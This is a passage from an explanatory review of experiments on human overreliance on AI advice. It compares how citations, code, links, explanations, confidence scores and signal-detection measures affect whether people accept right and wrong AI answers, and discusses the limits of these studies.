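Keeping the AI's wording also isn't the same as overreliance. Someone who corrected one crucial number would score almost the same as someone who corrected nothing, and someone who rewrote a sound draft in their own style would appear sceptical. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so we can't tell whether PaperTrail helped people remove errors.

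Some of the fall in trust may reflect annoyance with a crowded screen. Participants rated PaperTrail as significantly harder to use, and with both interfaces, people who found the system harder to use also trusted the model less. The trust questions were about the model alone, but the paper acknowledges that participants may not have separated it from the interface.

PaperTrail may have changed people's behaviour in a way the averages don't show. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more tended to keep more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Perhaps people using PaperTrail judged particular claims by the evidence rather than by their general attitude to the AI, but a sample of 26 is too small to establish that.

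### When people only rate what they see

Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people who used data analysis in their work. Participants rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). They saw the statements either alone, with program code and its output, or with a citation that showed the steps of the calculation.

In the first experiment, every statement was true. The average rating was 0.93 for statements alone, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. People who believed anything that came with an explanation would have given similar ratings, so this experiment can't show that citations improve judgement.

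The second experiment included four wrong statements.

| What participants saw | Rating of true statements | Rating of wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citation with the calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

Participants rated wrong statements as significantly less accurate when they saw citations than when they saw code or no explanation. However, the interface also marked the wrong number and the conflicting result in red for people who saw citations, but not for those who saw code, so the colour alone could have led participants to give low ratings. As in the mazes, a deployed system could add such marks only if it found the errors itself, and any errors it missed would appear in the same blue as true claims.

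The code group provides better evidence that seeing the calculation helps. Although nothing on their screens was marked as wrong, they rated true statements higher and wrong ones lower than people who saw only the statements. More than half of the code group had little or no programming experience. The group's average rating of wrong statements was almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so as a group they doubted these statements but did not clearly recognize the errors.

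Participants rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77 with citations, 1.80 with code and 1.37 with neither, although only the difference between citations and code was significant. People who saw citations gave the chatbot the lowest ratings even though they rated individual true statements highest. That is reasonable, because they could see that it had made four mistakes in ten statements.

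Participants did not have to accept or reject anything, so these experiments did not measure overreliance. The citation panel was also already open, whereas a real user would have to hover over a number to see it, so the results show how people judge a calculation they are shown, but not how often they would look for one.

The large experiment by Warren and colleagues is even further from testing evidence beside a claim. Its icons showed that sources existed but not what they contained, and participants never decided whether to follow the chatbot's advice. The icons had small effects on perceived accuracy and trust, from which we can infer little about how a quoted passage would affect whether people accept advice.

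The interviews in the same paper suggest why a confidence percentage is a poor substitute for a passage. Some people took the score as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person assumed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### What a nearby passage can hide

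The false claim about windmills in *Show me the evidence* came from a misrepresented quotation. According to the original, a poorly placed windmill might never generate as much energy as was used to build it, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. An interface that displayed only the first half would put a real source's words beside a false claim, and after ten seconds of reading them, Elena would be more confident that the claim was true.

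How much a supporting passage should reassure her depends on how easily the system could have found one for a false claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

odds after seeing a passage = odds before × P(passage found, if the claim is true) / P(passage found, if it is false)

Suppose three quarters of a chatbot's claims are true, so the odds that a given claim is true are 3 to 1. If the system finds a passage that seems to support the claim for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the odds for a claim shown with a passage rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If it finds one for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the odds rise only to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. If it searches until it finds something for nearly every claim, true or false, the odds stay at about 3 to 1. All three systems could show a user the same passage, so the user couldn't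 tell from it which system they were using.

Participants in the fact-checking study often noticed when an explanation misused its evidence. But they had only two documents to read, and the researchers warn that selective quotation may be harder to detect in longer or more complex material.

A passage shown as evidence for one claim may also support a different one. *VArify* includes an invented scenario in which a food scientist, Alice, asks which foods are recommended for patients with heart disease. The system's evidence links pineapple to the disease because pineapple supposedly contains ozone, a gas linked to heart disease in the system. When Alice opens the source excerpt, she finds that it describes pineapple treated with ozone, not pineapple that contains it. Readers can catch this error from the excerpt only if they read closely enough to notice the difference.

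Alice also wonders why the system found no foods that might help. It had matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition, so it missed much of the relevant evidence. No passage on the screen could have revealed this error, and she discovers it only by inspecting how the system translated her question into a search.

PaperTrail's list of omitted claims is one response to missing evidence, but it can include only claims the software has extracted from the papers it was given, so a contrary study outside those papers would not appear. In tests on two existing collections, the extraction method recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims. Gaps can also cause underreliance, because a true claim may appear unsupported when the software has failed to find its source.

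People may stop checking too early even when the contrary evidence is on the screen. In a preliminary study for VArify, five people used a simpler interface that placed an answer beside tables of the facts behind it. Participants often read the answer first and then searched the tables for matching words. One was satisfied after checking a couple of entries. VArify therefore shows a summary of the evidence first and hides the answer until the user ticks a box to confirm they have reviewed the summary. Six researchers tried this version, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the design reduces overreliance.

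Readers have little basis for judging the source of a quoted passage unless the interface names it. The fact-checking tool withheld the names of its sources so that familiar ones would not influence people, and participants looked for other clues, especially statistics. One said that numbers from "respectable sources" usually persuaded them to side with the AI, although the documents named no sources. A misleading passage full of figures might therefore be more convincing than an accurate one without them.

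Users also can't check a claim against information that neither they nor the system has. Alice began to investigate because she already knew that people don't usually consider pineapple bad for the heart. Someone without that knowledge might never have opened the excerpt.

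## Better discrimination or only less trust

A remedy can reduce overreliance by helping users tell right answers from wrong ones, or just by making them accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong. Most studies so far have tested one remedy each, on different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. The experiment with Theta, the fictional AI, is an exception because it tested explanations and links on the same people and questions.

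### Four gaps from one experiment

The agreement gaps can be calculated from the averages in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The gap was −11.0 points when people saw only Theta's answer, −4.6 with an explanation, +5.2 with links and +3.0 with both. It was negative for the answer alone because the researchers had kept questions that most people guess wrong, so the changes are more informative than the levels. Links raised the gap by 16.2 points and explanations raised it by 6.4, but adding an explanation to links lowered it by 2.2.

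Explanations increased overreliance but still brought the gap closer to zero. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 11. This would look like harm in a study that reported only overreliance, and like a small improvement in one that reported only the gap.

These differences between averages don't by themselves establish statistical significance. Each average comes from 308 answers, so a change in the gap has a standard error of about five points if the answers are treated as independent. The change from links is about three times the standard error, in line with the significant result Kim and colleagues reported. The change from explanations could easily be due to chance.

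### Judgement and willingness to accept

The agreement gap can be misleading when people accept nearly everything. Someone who accepts 98% of right advice and 88% of wrong advice has a gap of 10 points, and so does someone who accepts 55% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice. But the first person rejects wrong advice six times as often as right advice, while the second rejects it only slightly more often.

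Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Imagine that each answer strikes a user as more or less convincing, and that she accepts every answer above some cut-off. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between how convincing right and wrong answers seem on average. Bias, written *c*, describes where she puts the cut-off. If she accepts a share *a* of right advice and a share *w* of wrong advice, then

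*d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*w*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*a*) + *z*(*w*)]

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A *d′* of zero means she can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means she tends to accept advice, whatever its quality.

Berger and colleagues apply these formulas to cases where a person's initial answer differed from the AI's. Kim's participants gave no initial answer, so the figures below cover all their answers.

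| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement gap | Discrimination (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −11.0 points | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | −4.6 points | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | +5.2 points | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | +3.0 points | +0.10 | −0.79 |

Links improved discrimination by about half a standard deviation and hardly changed people's bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, so they did more than make people suspicious. Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept advice. Even with links, a *d′* of 0.15 is very low. Someone who accepted 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice would have a *d′* of about 2.

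The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues found a change in bias alone, with participants accepting more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict on a price. Others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 61.8% in the plainest version to 66.9% in the richest. But acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4% and acceptance of wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%, so the difference between them grew only slightly, from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues call a gain in accuracy without better judgement a "blind-adherence paradox", a term taken from earlier work.

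Seeing the two assessments agree persuaded participants. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which made agreement useless for judging its advice. Yet participants accepted 75% of wrong advice when they could see the agreement, compared with 62.5% when they could not. Seeing the assessments disagree had no effect. Both assessments came from the same model, so one could not independently confirm the other, as a page written by someone else can.

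Berger and colleagues also looked for better discrimination in 16 groups of participants who had received some form of AI explanation in earlier experiments, but found no clear pattern. In their ten datasets without explanations, people were often too reluctant to take advice. When their own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to right advice in 34% of cases and to wrong advice in about 20%. A remedy that only made such people more suspicious would make things worse.

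### How often the AI is right

Overall accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on right and wrong advice, weighted by *p*, the share of questions on which the AI is right. In Kim's experiment, adding an explanation to links raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 when Theta was wrong. Links alone and links with an explanation therefore do equally well when

6.5 × *p* = 8.7 × (1 − *p*)

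which gives a *p* of about 0.57. Below that, links alone produce more correct answers, and above it the combination does.

| Interface | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45% | 56% | 63% |
| Explanation | 48% | 63% | 72% |
| Links | 53% | 63% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 52% | 66% | 74% |
| User accepts everything | 50% | 75% | 90% |

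Links alone gave the best agreement gap, but with an AI that is right 90% of the time, users would get fewer answers right with them than with an explanation alone. Accepting every AI answer would produce more correct answers than any of the four interfaces once the AI was right more than about 54% of the time. Participants rejected at least a fifth of Theta's right answers under every design, and with an accurate AI those rejections would outnumber the mistakes they caught.

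Reducing trust can still be worthwhile, even if users then reject more right answers. In the experiment, rejecting a right answer meant giving a wrong one. Outside it, a user who doubts an answer can look elsewhere, which may take only a few minutes, while acting on a wrong answer may do lasting harm. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, removing the explanation and keeping the links would lead users to accept about 0.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 answers and reject about 6 more right ones. The change is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

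Other remedies have a break-even point similar to the 60% for two-sided explanations in the fact-checking study. A second opinion from peers who usually agreed with the AI would raise people's accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 67% of the time. In the meal task, making people pause or answer first would help them pick the right ingredient only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. Adding links to Theta's bare answer appears to have no break-even point, because it raised average accuracy on both right and wrong advice. Links would help however accurate the AI was, as long as the smaller gain on right advice is real.

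All these calculations assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, which is doubtful. Suppose Theta were right 98% of the time and people with links still rejected 26.6% of its right answers and 31.8% of its wrong ones. They would reject about 41 right answers for every wrong one. Anyone who got feedback would soon learn to reject less. They might also open fewer links, because most checks would turn up no error. People would probably accept a larger share of both right and wrong answers, and the break-even points would move.

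Berger and colleagues avoid the need for discrimination by not showing people the advice. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. The researchers estimated the tree's accuracy by combining recorded human and AI decisions from the ten datasets. The tree was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

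Accuracy with the tree was 10.4 points higher than with ordinary advice when the AI was right but 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong, so the overall gain did not come from catching more AI errors. The tree came out ahead because the AI was right 77% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, the advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. A team that cared only about overall accuracy might choose this design, but a team worried about the AI's mistakes might not.

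### The remedies side by side

The table compares each remedy with the alternative its researchers tested. Some figures are estimates from published results. A dash means there is no usable comparison.

| Remedy and alternative | What should change in the user's judgement | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Learning | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive instead of one-sided explanation (exercise) | She sees why the answer she expected is worse | 58% with either | No visible change | Later unaided score of 0.47 instead of 0.39 | – |
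| Two-sided instead of one-sided explanation (fact-checking) | She weighs the case against the answer | 65% → 44% | 87% → 73% | – | – |
| Counterfactuals added to a chart (therapists) | She sees what the AI's rating depends on | Down 31 points | Down 29 points | – | About 18 seconds more per decision |
| Highlighted path instead of answer only (hard mazes) | She can check the answer easily | About 67% → 27% | – | – | Easier to check, and people gave up pay for it |
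| Forced pause or first answer instead of immediate explanation (meals) | She thinks before accepting | 64% → 48% | About 72% → 67% | – | An extra step or a wait |
| Links instead of answer only (Theta) | She can check outside material | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | – | 11 to 30 seconds more per question |
| Detailed matching of claims to sources instead of simple highlighting (PaperTrail) | She compares each claim with its evidence | – | – | – | Harder to use |

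The percentages can't be used to rank the remedies because the tasks, participants and alternatives all differed, but the direction of the changes is more useful. Two-sided explanations and counterfactuals reduced acceptance of right advice as well as wrong advice, so much of their effect was greater caution. Links are the only remedy in the table for which average acceptance of right advice rose and average acceptance of wrong advice fell. Highlighted paths may have had the same effect, but the researchers did not publish the share of right advice accepted.

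The learning column is nearly empty because, among these experiments, only the exercise study tested people again without the AI.

Classifying remedies simply as working or not working can obscure these differences. Raees and Papangelis list both cognitive forcing and second opinions as positive influences on appropriate reliance. But for film reviews, second opinions widened the agreement gap without improving accuracy, so whether they succeeded depends on which error matters more.

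### Different support for different tasks

Ordinary explanations can also help people judge advice, at least on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of support on RAVEN puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and on logic questions from the LSAT. The participants were university students paid for each correct answer.

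In a preliminary study, 27 students answered each RAVEN puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly when they saw the explanation.

A larger RAVEN experiment assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Students without AI scored 24.6%, and those with it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. It made no significant difference whether the AI's answer came alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it, or with the probability the model gave each option. Students with the written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors and those who saw probabilities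 corrected 38%, but the difference was not quite significant.

Written explanations did much better on the LSAT questions. Eighty students in four groups got answers from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six out of ten questions.

| What came with the AI's answer | Right advice accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
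| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who had the AI's explanations were more accurate both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They also scored higher than the AI's own 60%, which they could not have done just by accepting its answers more often.

An error counted as corrected here only if the student chose the right option. A student could reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so the share of errors corrected can be lower than 100% minus overreliance. Students with AI-written explanations accepted at most 52.5% of wrong answers, so their agreement gap was at least 37 points. For students without an explanation, the possible range is too wide to compare the two gaps.

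Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked better on the LSAT because the questions, like the explanations, were in words. A reader can compare a sentence in the explanation with one in the question, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. But the tasks also used different models, and the quality of the explanations may have differed. Probabilities may have helped less on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities for its wrong answers.

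The LSAT result needs replication. Each group had 20 students and saw only four wrong answers. The published test statistics for overall accuracy and for errors corrected are also identical to two decimal places, although the scores differ, so one was probably copied by mistake. The advantage in overall accuracy is large, but the evidence that explanations helped students catch errors is weaker.

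### How far the experiments carry over

Even a well-run comparison may give a poor estimate of how much people overrely on AI in ordinary use. Experiments often ask for 20 to 50 decisions in a row, and participants may get tired or bored. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether this affects the results. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. An AI suggested an answer for each biography, and one suggestion in every block of five was wrong.

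Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions, or about 13 points between the first block and the last. People who did all the tasks in one session also sped up, from about 24 seconds per biography to about 10. This looks like fading effort, though participants may also have come to trust the AI because it was usually right. If so, overreliance could also grow in a real job.

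To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do only five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. If fatigue caused the overreliance, these participants should have overrelied less. They did not, and in one analysis they overrelied more. But some complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the study less tiring. The experiment also had only 47 people in four groups, so its results don't establish the cause.

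Long sessions may change the result of a comparison between two interfaces, because tired participants may ignore a link they would have opened on the first question. The comparison is still fair if both groups do the same number of tasks. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time.

Participants also differ from the people who use these systems at work. Crowd workers and students often lack the knowledge to check an answer and a stake in whether it is right. Specialists could make better use of a source or a calculation, but being good at a task may not make someone good at using advice. Berger and colleagues examined datasets that included dermatologists and doctors performing colonoscopies, and found that people who did well alone were not systematically better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

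Chatbot users can also ask follow-up questions, whereas Kim's participants saw one fixed response but could write down a question they would have liked to ask. They wrote one in 67.5% of cases when they rejected a wrong answer, 46.5% when they rejected a right one, and 33.4% when they accepted Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. A longer conversation might therefore help people who already have doubts more than those who have accepted a mistake without noticing it.

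The largest difference may be the number of errors. In most of these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the advice was wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Theta's 50% error rate was far higher than that of the best systems of the time. As models improve, their mistakes become rarer, and the ones that remain are probably harder to spot. Developers can easily find and fix explanations that contradict themselves, so the remaining errors may be coherent arguments from false premises, or claims that a real web page also gets wrong. None of the experiments compared here tested the remedies under such conditions, so any prediction about whether their benefits would shrink rests on reasoning alone.

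Such a test would be hard to run. Kim's 308 participants saw four wrong answers each, or 1,232 in total. If only 2% of answers were wrong, the same number of people would have to judge 200 answers each to see as many wrong ones. A session that long might affect their judgement as much as the interface did.
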